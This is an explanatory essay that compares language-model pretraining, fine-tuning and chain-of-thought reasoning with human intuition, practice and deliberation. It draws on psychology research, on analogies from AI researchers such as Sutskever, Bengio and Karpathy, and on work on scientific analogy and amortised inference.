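# How the stages of AI training are compared with human intuition, practice and deliberation

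## What do the training stages do, and what are intuition, practice and deliberation?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers in a neural network, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is any later training that adjusts the pretrained model. Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

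People who explain AI systems often compare pretraining to gaining intuition, fine-tuning to practising a skill, and a chain of thought to deliberation. The ideas of intuition, practice and deliberation come from psychology, where each has its own research literature.

### Pretraining

Models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Each run of the network from input to next token is called a forward pass. In an ordinary model, this pass goes through the same number of layers however hard the question is. *How models are made*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, uses OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 as its example, which has 96 layers.

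To get from single tokens to whole replies, Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, imagine a film script in which a person asks an AI assistant something and the assistant's answer is torn off. A machine that can predict one word can restore the answer: predict a word, add it to the script, feed the longer script back in, and repeat. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the same idea as a formula. The probability of a reply *y* to a prompt *x* is

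$$P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

where $y_1$ is the first token of the reply, $y_2$ the second, and $y_T$ the last. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and whatever the model has already written. A reply of *T* tokens takes *T* forward passes.

During pretraining the text already exists, so there is always a correct next token to compare with. The error on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The pretraining loss is the average of this over a text of *N* tokens:

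$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position *t* in the text and $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it.

Suppose the text contains the line "17 × 24 = 408", and the model, given the text up to the equals sign, assigns 408 a probability of 0.1. (The figure is invented, and the example treats 408 as a single token.) The loss on that token is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. If training later raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.105. After each prediction, backpropagation works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Training then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

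Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. It is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, and lower is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.9 on one occasion and 0.1 on another has an average loss of 1.20 and a perplexity of about 3.3, which is the uncertainty of a choice among about 3.3 equally likely tokens.

On average, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Roitman works through a case with two outcomes, one of which happens 70% of the time. A forecast of 0.7 for that outcome has an expected loss of 0.611, compared with 0.764 for an overconfident 0.9 and 0.693 for an underconfident 0.5. So pretraining pushes a model towards a well-calibrated sense of what usually comes next, which is probably part of why it brings intuition to mind.

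Pretraining produces a base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training the predictor. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI measured this on a fixed set of its own code held out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to the data and found that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

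### Fine-tuning

A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Supervised fine-tuning deals with this by training the model to reproduce good answers that people have written to sample prompts. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, on a much smaller and more carefully prepared set of text.

The effect on behaviour can be large. The UT Austin slides cite a comparison in which human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and only pretraining. According to the slides, the comparison measured helpfulness on one set of prompts, not ability in general. InstructGPT had also been trained with reinforcement learning, the other main kind of fine-tuning.

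In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Lambert's *Lecture 5*, from a course on post-training, gives an example that a program can score. The model is asked to add up all the prime numbers below 20, and it gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77. Nobody needs to supply the working. For code, the score can come from running tests. A function that should return the nth Fibonacci number passes if it returns 55 for the tenth. An explanation of opportunity cost can't be checked this way, so its score has to come from a second model that has learned to imitate human rankings.

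Both kinds of fine-tuning change the weights, and so does distillation. Distillation trains a model to directly give the answers that another model gave, or that the same model gave after thinking for longer.

### Answering with or without a chain of thought

An immediate answer is one with no chain of thought before it. Lambert shows two replies to the prime-number question. The reasoning model begins with a marked-off stretch of thinking, in which it tests the numbers from 2 upwards and keeps a running total (5, 10, 17, 28, 41, 58, 77) before answering. The standard model has no such stretch, but it lists the eight primes before giving their sum, so its reply still includes some working. A strictly immediate answer would be just the number 77. The distinction between immediate and reasoned answers is therefore less sharp in practice than in the definitions.

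A reasoning model is trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a useful chain of thought. A model can also carry out several steps of computation in its layers within a forward pass, without writing them as text. This is called latent reasoning.

Neither prompting a model nor having it think longer changes its weights. According to the UT Austin slides, a prompt alters the network's internal activity only for that one call. Qwen 3, an open model from April 2025, has a setting that turns thinking on or off, and DeepSeek's V4 preview of April 2026 also offers two reasoning modes. In each model, the same weights produce the answers in both modes. Pachocki's post, as summarized by overfeed.news, adds that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so perplexity, the measure of pretraining progress, measures something separate from how long a model thinks.

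### Intuition, practice and deliberation in people

Kahneman took the labels System 1 and System 2 from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West and made them famous in a 2011 book, excerpted as *Of 2 Minds*. System 1 is fast, automatic thinking, such as completing "bread and …", reading a billboard, answering 2 + 2 or, for a chess master, finding a strong move. System 2 is thinking that takes effort and attention, such as filling in a tax form or checking a complicated argument, and it goes wrong when attention wanders. Kahneman calls the two systems useful fictions, and some psychologists doubt that the mind divides this way.

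Intuition belongs with System 1. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) quotes Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation leads an expert to something already in memory, which provides the answer. Kahneman's System 1 also includes things people are born ready to do, like orienting towards a loud noise or fearing spiders. Deliberation belongs with System 2 and is effortful thinking in an orderly series of steps.

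Much of the first kind of thinking comes from practice. *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of processing. Controlled processing needs attention, usually takes items one at a time and is easy to redirect. Automatic processing handles many items in parallel and is hard to suppress once learned. In one experiment, four people looked for any of four target consonants in a stream of letters, shown two at a time for a fifth of a second. Targets always came from one set of nine consonants and distractors from another. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets they caught rose from just over 50% to about 90%, and they reported that they no longer rehearsed the letters in their heads. Psychologists call this state, in which a skill runs quickly and needs little attention, automaticity.

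Then the experimenters swapped the two sets. The subjects' hit rate fell below what it had been when they were beginners. They had first taken about 900 trials to reach 90%, and they took about 2,100 to get back to it.

In 1967, Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided learning a skill into three phases. In the cognitive phase, the learner has to attend to every step and is slow and often wrong. In the associative phase, accuracy improves and conscious control matters less. In the autonomous phase, performance is fast, accurate and nearly effortless. *C-SMB 2.0*, a review of research on learned movement sequences, describes the model as a loose interpretation of everyday observation and data on aimed movements, so it is better to treat the model as a description of what learning a skill looks like than as an established mechanism.

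### 17 × 24, three ways

Kahneman illustrates slow thinking with the product 17 × 24. The example is convenient because both a person and a model can reach the answer by intuition, practice or deliberation.

A person who sees 17 × 24 knows at once that it is a multiplication and has a vague idea of the size of the result. Kahneman's readers would immediately reject 12,609 and 123 but could not rule out 568 without doing some work. A model that has to answer immediately puts "17 × 24 =" through one forward pass and gets a probability for each possible next token. Most of the probability may be on 408, or several plausible numbers may share it. Either way, the model gives an exact number, whereas the person has only a range and can decline to go further.

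**After practice.** Tenison and Anderson (2016), in *From computation to automization*, model what happens as people become familiar with particular arithmetic problems. In the model, which follows Fitts and Posner's phases, people first compute the answer, later retrieve it from memory, and finally respond automatically to a problem they recognise. In the training study *Oscillatory EEG Correlates of Arithmetic Strategies*, the 20 participants said they had retrieved the answer on 50% of the drilled multiplication problems they got right, against 9% of new ones. Across multiplication and a second, spatial task, they took 1.47 seconds on drilled problems and 2.47 seconds on new ones.

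The equivalent for a model is fine-tuning on thousands of products with their answers. In the invented figures above, this raises the probability of 408 from 0.1 to 0.9. The model may have stored that one fact, or its layers may have become better at multiplying, and a low loss on this single line doesn't show which happened. The time per forward pass stays the same because the number of layers is fixed. So while practice makes a person faster, it makes the model's immediate answer more accurate, and saves time only if the model used to write out steps and now skips them.

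A person or a model can work out 17 × 24 in steps: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. The person recalls a procedure learned at school and has to hold 340 in mind while working out 68. This is a strain, and Kahneman notes that the pupils dilate. The model writes out the same steps token by token, and each token becomes input to the next forward pass. Because the intermediate results are in the text, the model only has to add 340 and 68 when it reaches the answer, rather than compute the whole product in one pass.

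### The standard mapping

| In the model | Likened to | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Intuition | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Practice | Yes |
| Chain of thought | Deliberation | No |

This is the usual version, though not the only one. Roitman calls large language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce a reply slowly, one token at a time, and reserves the System 1 label for models built to return a decision in one or a few passes. The disagreement is mostly about what to compare, since a language model's single forward pass looks like System 1, while a long written reply from the same model looks more like System 2.

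A bigger problem, visible in the last column, is that writing a chain of thought is a way of running a model, not a stage of training it. Pretraining and fine-tuning change the model's weights and then end, while the weights stay fixed when the model writes a chain of thought. The UT Austin slides list pretraining, post-training (their term for fine-tuning) and running the model as three stages, but also state that only the first two change the weights.

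The human column also mixes processes that change a mind with ways of using one, but not in the same places. Practice changes a person over time, so it matches fine-tuning reasonably well. Deliberation uses the mind a person already has, so it matches a chain of thought. Intuition also uses an existing mind, yet the table pairs it with pretraining, which is a training stage. It would fit better with a model's immediate answer, which also uses the model as it is. Pretraining would then match whatever gave the person their intuitions.

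People also don't separate learning a task from performing it as models do. Shiffrin and Schneider's subjects had no separate training period, and each trial was both an attempt at the task and practice at it. Someone who works out 17 × 24 on paper may remember 408 tomorrow. Working it out in a chain of thought doesn't change a model's weights, so the model will have to work it out again unless a developer includes that text in later training.

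The distinction is especially easy to miss with the word "reasoning", which can refer to either a training stage or a mode of use. Reinforcement learning is a training stage that gives a reasoning model its tendency to write useful working, while writing that working for a given question is a mode of use. Lambert plots the two separately, showing that performance rises with more reinforcement learning and also when a finished model spends more computation on its answer.

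## Who drew the comparisons, and when does an analogy explain?

### The one-second rule

The comparison between neural networks and fast human thinking is older than language models, and it began as a calculation about neurons. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond. *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, a paper from the 1980s, combines the two figures into a "hundred-step-rule". If one step takes 5 milliseconds, then

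$$\frac{0.5\ \text{seconds}}{0.005\ \text{seconds per step}} = 100\ \text{steps}$$

So the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row, even if many neurons work in parallel at each step. The best AI programs for such tasks took millions of steps. In *Computational Constraints from Biology* (1984), Jerry Feldman used the hundred-step limit to rule out explanations of how people think. He saw it as a reason to doubt the theories of mind that then dominated cognitive science, which relied on central control and the manipulation of symbols.

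Ilya Sutskever, who worked at Google and later co-founded OpenAI, applied the same reasoning to machines in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a guest blog post from January 2015. He started from the claim that a human neuron fires at most 100 times a second, which is about 10 times in 0.1 seconds. He concluded that a large artificial network with 10 layers "can do anything a human can in 0.1 seconds", such as recognising a face or an emotion. He added that if even one person could do a very complex task in a fraction of a second, that was strong evidence that a large network could do it too.

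The argument treats one firing of a neuron as equivalent to one layer of a network. Sutskever wrote that this was "not scientific fact", since real neurons might be much more or much less powerful than artificial ones. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises him for making the same assumption in a 2024 talk. The exact figure of 10 was never very reliable. The best vision networks had 25 layers or more by August 2015 and were getting deeper every year, Sutskever told Beyer (2015) in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*.

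Training can also fail to find weights that would let a network do a task. Sutskever writes in his post that he was shocked to learn that a network with two hidden layers can sort a list of numbers, so he trained a small one to sort ten 6-bit numbers, and did it easily. He then tried parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. He succeeded with 25 bits and with 29, but never with 31, although suitable weights exist for a network with one hidden layer of 31 simple units.

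Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, popularised the idea. Ng (2016) told executives in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. He didn't mention neurons in the article, but he did note that a photo tagger needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures and that speech recognition needed tens of thousands of hours of audio. In a later talk, transcribed in *AI is the new electricity*, Ng called the rule "highly imperfect" and extended it to longer jobs, such as a security guard's shift, which he said is mostly a series of one-second judgements.

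The rule worked well for recognition tasks. Sutskever had already helped to win an image-recognition contest in 2012 with a deep network, as MIT Technology Review's *Ilya Sutskever, 29* recounts, and machine vision and speech recognition are now ordinary products. Driving took longer. Mitchell (2021) points out in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that several companies promised self-driving cars by 2020 and missed the date. Driverless taxis arrived later. Ng had warned that one-second tasks are often part of a larger process, as they clearly are in driving.

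Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also objects to the rule itself. She thinks it vastly underestimates unconscious thought, because people don't notice most of the work their minds do and so assume that quick thinking is simple. This is a fair criticism of Ng's wording, which includes no reason for drawing the line at one second. It is weaker against Sutskever's version. Recognising a face may require an enormously complicated set of connections, but his argument depends only on the brain using them in a few steps.

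Models now produce new mathematics that would take a person far longer than a second, so one second is not the limit of what AI can do. Ng never wrote that it was, though a reader could easily have taken him to mean that. Sutskever's reasoning from 2015 helps explain why models can do more. He told Beyer that a network gets its power from the steps it takes in sequence, and that models able to take more of them should do even better. A chain of thought adds such steps. When GPT-3 answers immediately, it takes 96 steps, one for each layer. If it first writes 20 tokens of working, the answer comes from the 21st forward pass, after a path of up to 21 × 96 = 2,016 layers. (This count is generous, because each written token carries only a little information back to the first layer.) The guard's judgements, by contrast, mostly don't depend on each other, so making more of them takes longer but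 doesn't require a longer chain of dependent steps.

At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, Sutskever put the 0.1-second argument in psychological terms, saying that deep learning so far had essentially been "replicating human intuition" (transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*). He contrasted this with reasoning, and said that a system becomes less predictable the more it reasons.

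"Intuition" here means a quick answer from a network that has finished training, not pretraining itself. Sutskever first made the argument about networks that learned from labelled pictures. In the 2015 post, he called learning without labels, which includes pretraining, "completely mysterious".

### From System 1 to System 2

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, built a research programme around Kahneman's two labels. He set it out at NeurIPS in December 2019, in a lecture called *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. Bengio thought existing networks did the kind of thing System 1 does, which is fast, unconscious and hard to put into words. He wanted networks that could also reason in sequence, plan, and cope with situations unlike their training data. Someone who has always driven on the right uses roughly this ability to drive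 on the left on their first day in Britain, by going slowly and paying attention.

Bengio proposed extending neural networks rather than adding the hand-written symbols and rules of older AI. An attention mechanism would select a few pieces of information at a time, as conscious thought seems to. The network would store much of its knowledge as links that each connect a few high-level concepts, such as "if I drop the ball, it will fall". It would also learn what causes what, so that when one part of the world changed, it would need to update only one part of its knowledge.

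Bengio's comparison is more demanding than Sutskever's because it covers what a network knows as well as how many steps it takes. Reasoning models do work in sequence and in language, but developers achieved this by training ordinary pretrained models to write useful text, without having to build in a separate store of causal knowledge. Their success therefore supports Bengio's goal more than his proposed method.

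Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, applied the labels System 1 and System 2 to language models in two talks in 2023. In *State of GPT*, in May, he explained that a model spends the same amount of computation on every token, so it does better on a hard question if it spreads the work over many tokens. In *Intro to Large Language Models*, in November, he contrasted 2 + 2 with Kahneman's 17 × 24 and said that language models had only System 1. He wanted a model that could take half an hour over a question to give a better answer.

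OpenAI, where Karpathy was working at the time, had already made some progress towards this. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates the first convincing results, from a project called RLSlow, to mid-2023. In September 2024 the company presented its first reasoning model, o1, and compared it to a person who thinks for a long time before answering a difficult question. On the 2024 papers of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, solved 12%.

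OpenAI also published two graphs, which Lambert (2026) reproduces in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. One shows o1's AIME accuracy rising with reinforcement learning, and the other shows it rising with computation spent on answering. A person thinking for a long time is a good match for the second graph. The first looks more like the progress of a student who has had more lessons, which the comparison with deliberation doesn't account for.

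### Karpathy's textbook

In 2025 Karpathy offered a comparison that does include lessons. His post, which Limboy reprints, matches each of the three kinds of material in any textbook with a stage of training.

| In the textbook | What the student does | Stage of training | What the model gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposition | Reads and takes in background knowledge | Pretraining | Text from the internet |
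| Worked problems with solutions | Imitates an expert | Supervised fine-tuning | Ideal responses written by people |
| Practice problems, usually with only the final answer | Tries things until something works | Reinforcement learning | Problems with a way to score the result |

Karpathy added that language models had so far trained on plenty of exposition and worked problems, while practice problems were still "a nascent, emerging frontier". He said that models "have to read, and they have to practice", and he thought that making training data for a model was no different from writing a textbook for it.

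The table lists ways of learning, whereas the System 1 and System 2 comparisons are about ways of thinking. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to have a quick, passive part and a slow, active part. But a student can practice by guessing the answer to a problem or by working through it for an hour. Similarly, a developer can get a base model to write out its working, or turn off the thinking in a model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning. Evidence that fine-tuning resembles practice is therefore little help in judging whether a chain of thought resembles deliberation.

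Popular explanations have kept Karpathy's structure but changed the setting. *How we teach AI models* (Robinson, 2026) uses basketball. Pretraining is reading every book about the game, supervised fine-tuning is studying film of great players, and reinforcement learning is playing while a coach comments on each decision. Robinson adds that a model doesn't learn on the job, so people have to write down what it should remember in files for it to read next time.

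In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge, fine-tuning as letting the model access it, and the surrounding software as letting the model apply it. Raschka doesn't compare the model to a student or an athlete, and the account differs from the textbook analogy in an important way. People expect practice to give a student an ability that reading didn't, but on Raschka's account fine-tuning makes the model better at using what it already has.

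### What makes an analogy explanatory?

Philosophers and psychologists have studied how analogies work in science, and two of their ideas are useful for judging the textbook version.

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, set out the first in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Her main example compares gas molecules to billiard balls. Hesse called the known similarities, such as moving and colliding, the positive analogy. The known differences, such as billiard balls having colours that molecules lack, make up the negative analogy. The remaining properties, where nobody yet knows whether the two are alike, form the neutral analogy. Hesse thought an analogy's value to a working scientist came from this neutral part, because it suggests predictions to test.

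The textbook version has a solid positive analogy, because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce an expert's answers and reinforcement learning gives it problems without their solutions. On the negative side, a textbook mixes its three kinds of material in each chapter, while a model does most of its reading before it starts on the exercises. A model also reads trillions of words, far more than any student. And the training data separates exposition from worked examples and exercises much less cleanly than a textbook does. The internet contains textbooks, so a model meets many examples and exercises during pretraining, as text to predict.

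The neutral analogy includes the disagreement with Raschka over whether practice adds new abilities or only improves access to old ones. A researcher could test this by giving a base model hundreds of attempts at each of a set of hard problems, then checking whether the fine-tuned model solves any that the base model never solved. The neutral analogy also includes whether good habits carry over from one subject to another, as a teacher would hope. Robinson mentions new research suggesting that a model rewarded for honesty in one domain becomes more truthful in others.

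Karpathy concluded from the comparison that models had done too few exercises and should do more. The field went in this direction. Raschka writes that reinforcement learning with checkable answers, along with the software around models, got most of the attention in 2025 and 2026. This was a weak test of the analogy, though, because o1 had shown what reinforcement learning could do some months before Karpathy wrote.

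The other idea comes from *Structure-Mapping*, a 1983 paper by the American psychologist Dedre Gentner. Her best-known example is the comparison of an atom to the solar system. People carry over relations between the sun and a planet: the planet revolves around the sun, the sun attracts the planet, and the sun is more massive. They don't carry over the sun's own properties, such as being yellow and hot. They also drop the relation that the sun is hotter than the planet, because it plays no part in explaining the orbit. Gentner's principle of systematicity is that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system, especially one linked by causes.

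In these terms, it matters little that a textbook and a training set both consist of text. Robinson's comparison to a basketball player, who spends most of the time on a court, works about as well as the textbook comparison.

The comparison with practice problems fits best because a whole chain of causes carries over from the student to the model. When the answer key gives only the final answer, the student has to find a method, and success makes the student more likely to use it again. Reinforcement learning with a checkable answer works the same way. In both cases, the method may be one that no expert ever demonstrated, and a wrong method can succeed if it gives the right result. In Lambert's prime-number problem, a list that wrongly includes 9 and leaves out 2 and 7 also adds up to 77, so it would get the full reward. A teacher who marks only final answers would make the same mistake.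 The analogy therefore explains something about training that a newcomer might not have expected.

The difference between exposition and worked problems carries over less well. A student reads a chapter to understand it and studies a worked problem to copy the method, but a model learns from both in the same way. Someone who relied on the textbook comparison would probably guess that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are different kinds of learning, when the mechanism changes more between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

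### Names that assume the answer

Some comparisons rest on a name alone, with no argument that the name fits. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics in a 1976 passage that Mitchell quotes. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

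Mitchell found plenty of recent examples. An IBM executive claimed that the company's Watson program could "read" all the health-care texts in the world in seconds. Researchers name their tests just as hopefully. When a program beat the human score on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name, headline writers announced that computers were getting better than people at reading, although the test covered only a narrow part of what reading involves. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report covering a talk by Mitchell on the same subject, also uses reading as the example. Once people say that a program reads, it seems natural to believe that it does something close to what a human reader does.

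Karpathy calls pretraining "reading", and the words "practice" and "reasoning" carry the same risk. To apply McDermott's test, suppose reinforcement learning were called Stage G3 and defined only as making high-scoring attempts more likely. The claim that a model's accuracy rises with the amount of Stage G3 would still be supported, because OpenAI has a graph of it. The claim that after enough Stage G3 a model will no longer need to write out its steps would look like a guess, because it sounds reasonable only when the stage is called practice and people think of what practice does for them.

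Mitchell argues that even if everyone in the field knows these words are shorthand, they can shape how experts think about their systems without the experts noticing. This seems right, but it isn't a reason to give up human words altogether. McDermott's phrase "until proven innocent" leaves room for a name that has been shown to be justified, and a vocabulary made up of labels like G0034 would be very hard to think with.

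Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that the current language for describing language models hinders research on aligning them, and that better terms would probably correspond more closely to what happens in training. He proposes the term "cognitive pattern" for a computation inside the model that certain contexts trigger and that influences what the model does. Training can strengthen or weaken these patterns. The term still borrows from psychology, but its definition does not refer to people, and Betley judges it by whether it helps researchers understand, predict and align models.

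Mitchell now describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence", and in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) she recommends studying it with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals, who can't explain how they do things either. The discussion includes a cautionary tale about Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. Many educated people who watched him believed he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans got nearly all of them wrong. He had been watching the questioners, who tensed slightly as he tapped and relaxed when he reached the right number.

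## Is pretraining like gaining intuition, schooling or evolution?

These comparisons lead to different expectations about pretraining. If it is like gaining intuition, the model's immediate answers should be good in some subjects and bad in others, as experts' hunches are. If it is like schooling, giving the model easy material first should help. If it is like evolution, the need for trillions of words should not be surprising, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years.

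### Intuition as recognition

Simon (1992), in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, explains intuition with an imaginary cook. A friend asks her how long a dish should stay in the oven. She answers promptly, then adds that she has no systematic rules and just uses her intuition, which is all a matter of experience. Simon thought this was a fair summary of the research on experts. He pictured an expert's memory as an indexed encyclopedia made of rules, each with a condition and an action. For example, the symptoms a doctor notices bring a diagnosis to mind, and the diagnosis brings a treatment to mind. The doctor may be unable to list the cues, just as most people can't list the features by which they recognise a friend.

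According to Simon, a chess master who plays many weaker opponents at once relies on this kind of intuition, with hardly any analysis, and plays only a little worse than in a tournament.

A base model's immediate answer is like the master's quick move, and pretraining is like the years of play behind that move.

Pretraining produces more than recognition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) about an early surprise from around the time of OpenAI's GPT-2. Given a list of house sizes and prices, the model continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the numbers. It did this badly, but it had never seen those numbers, so it can't have been looking up a stored answer. Karpathy drew a related distinction in his own interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is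 still a decade away* (2025). He thinks pretraining does two unrelated things: it picks up knowledge, and it builds small general-purpose procedures inside the network. Simon's encyclopedia is a poor picture of those procedures, though it suits the knowledge.

### When is an intuition worth trusting?

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitions go wrong. Gary Klein, another psychologist, studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. When Kahneman and Klein wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition develops when the environment is regular enough that cues reliably predict outcomes, and when people can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

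Fire commanders work under fairly good conditions for developing intuition, but stock pickers don't, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Conditions are also poor for long-range political forecasters, and the experts in one long study did no better than untrained newspaper readers. People can also learn the wrong lesson from their environment. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease to the patients he suspected and his hunches kept coming true.

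Pretraining provides better feedback than any human profession, because the model immediately gets an exact score on each of trillions of predictions. But the score depends only on what somebody wrote next, and text can have regular patterns even when the world it describes does not. A well-calibrated base model's probabilities therefore match what people write. For example, if 80% of the texts that finish a certain sentence finish it with a myth, the model gets the lowest loss by giving the myth a probability of 0.8.

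Written text also leaves out some of what experts know. Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found that some of their cues weren't in the medical literature, and that a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A model trained on the literature of the time could not have learned the missing cues, and it might have reasoned from the signs in adults and reached the wrong conclusion.

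Applied to pretraining, then, the two conditions suggest roughly this:

| Subject | Is there a pattern to learn? | What usually comes next in the text | Expected immediate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products of small numbers | Yes | The right answer | Good |
| Python code | Yes | Code that mostly works | Good |
| An obscure programming language | Yes | The right answer, but examples are scarce | Poor |
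| Infections in newborns | Yes | Only the signs that somebody wrote down | Mixed |
| A popular myth | Yes | Often the myth | Fluent and wrong |
| Next year's share prices | Hardly any | A confident forecast | No better than chance |

The row about an obscure language has some evidence behind it. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, gave models simple jobs in two odd programming languages, with the full rules and worked examples in the prompt. One language has only eight commands. GPT-4o, which could easily print a two-letter word in Python, managed it in this language 2% of the time after one example and 13% of the time after ten. It did much better in the other language, Befunge, going from 72% to 98% with four examples and 100% with ten, yet it never wrote a working Befunge program for factorials. OpenAI's o1 printed the word in the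 eight-command language 71% of the time after one example, but almost never managed to sort five items. (Its advantage could come from its extra training, from the chain of thought, or from both.)

These models are from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. Kahneman and Klein would expect the unevenness. They call it fractionated expertise and think it is typical of professionals. An auditor, for example, may be good with unpaid invoices but poor at noticing fraud, and neither the auditor nor the client can easily tell where the skill stops. They also warn that a person's confidence in an intuition is a bad guide to whether it is right.

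### Amortised inference

The most exact form of the intuition comparison comes from statistics. Suppose that 30% of the writers in a collection of text are British and the rest are American. The British use British spellings 98% of the time and the Americans 2% of the time. (These figures are invented.) A text contains the word "colour", and its writer is about to write either "favourite" or "favorite". Bayes' rule gives the probability that the writer is British:

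$$P(\text{British} \mid \text{colour}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.98}{0.3 \times 0.98 + 0.7 \times 0.02} \approx 0.955$$

The probability of "favourite" is then 0.955 × 0.98 + 0.045 × 0.02, or about 0.94.

This was easy because there was only one hidden fact to work out. With thousands of hidden facts that affect one another, an exact calculation is usually out of reach, and a program has to search for a good approximation. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Predictive Coding*, contrast two ways to do this. Call the observation *x* and the hidden cause *z*. A belief $q_\lambda(z)$ gives a probability to each possible cause, and the numbers λ specify the belief. (In the spelling example, λ is just the probability that the writer is British.) A quantity called the variational free energy measures how badly a belief fits:

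$$F(\lambda, x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda(z)}\left[\ln q_\lambda(z) - \ln p(z, x)\right]$$

It is lowest when the belief matches the answer from Bayes' rule. Iterative inference starts a new search for every observation:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda} F(\lambda, x)$$

Amortised inference searches only once, over a whole collection of data *D*. It looks for the weights φ of a network $f_\phi$ that turns any observation directly into a belief:

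$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[F(f_\phi(x), x)\right]$$

After that, computing each new belief takes one forward pass. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) explains that the name comes from accounting, where to amortise an expense is to spread it over time. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) describe amortisation as investing computation up front so that later answers come quickly.

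The pretraining loss has the same structure, with one set of weights and an average over a huge amount of text. In the spelling example, the loss is lowest when the model gives "favourite" a probability of 0.94 after "colour", because it follows 94% of the time. The model learns this probability without anybody telling it which writers are British. So a base model can immediately give the result of an inference without carrying it out step by step.

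Strictly speaking, the network in the formula returns a belief about a hidden cause, while a language model predicts the next token. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) calls a short correct answer from a well-trained model amortised inference, but notes in a footnote that this is an analogy and not the formal sense of the term. The analogy still seems close enough to be useful. Unlike the comparison with gaining intuition, it predicts that some answers will be worse than a fresh search would have found, because the weights are a compromise across all the cases they have to serve. Statisticians call this difference the amortisation gap.

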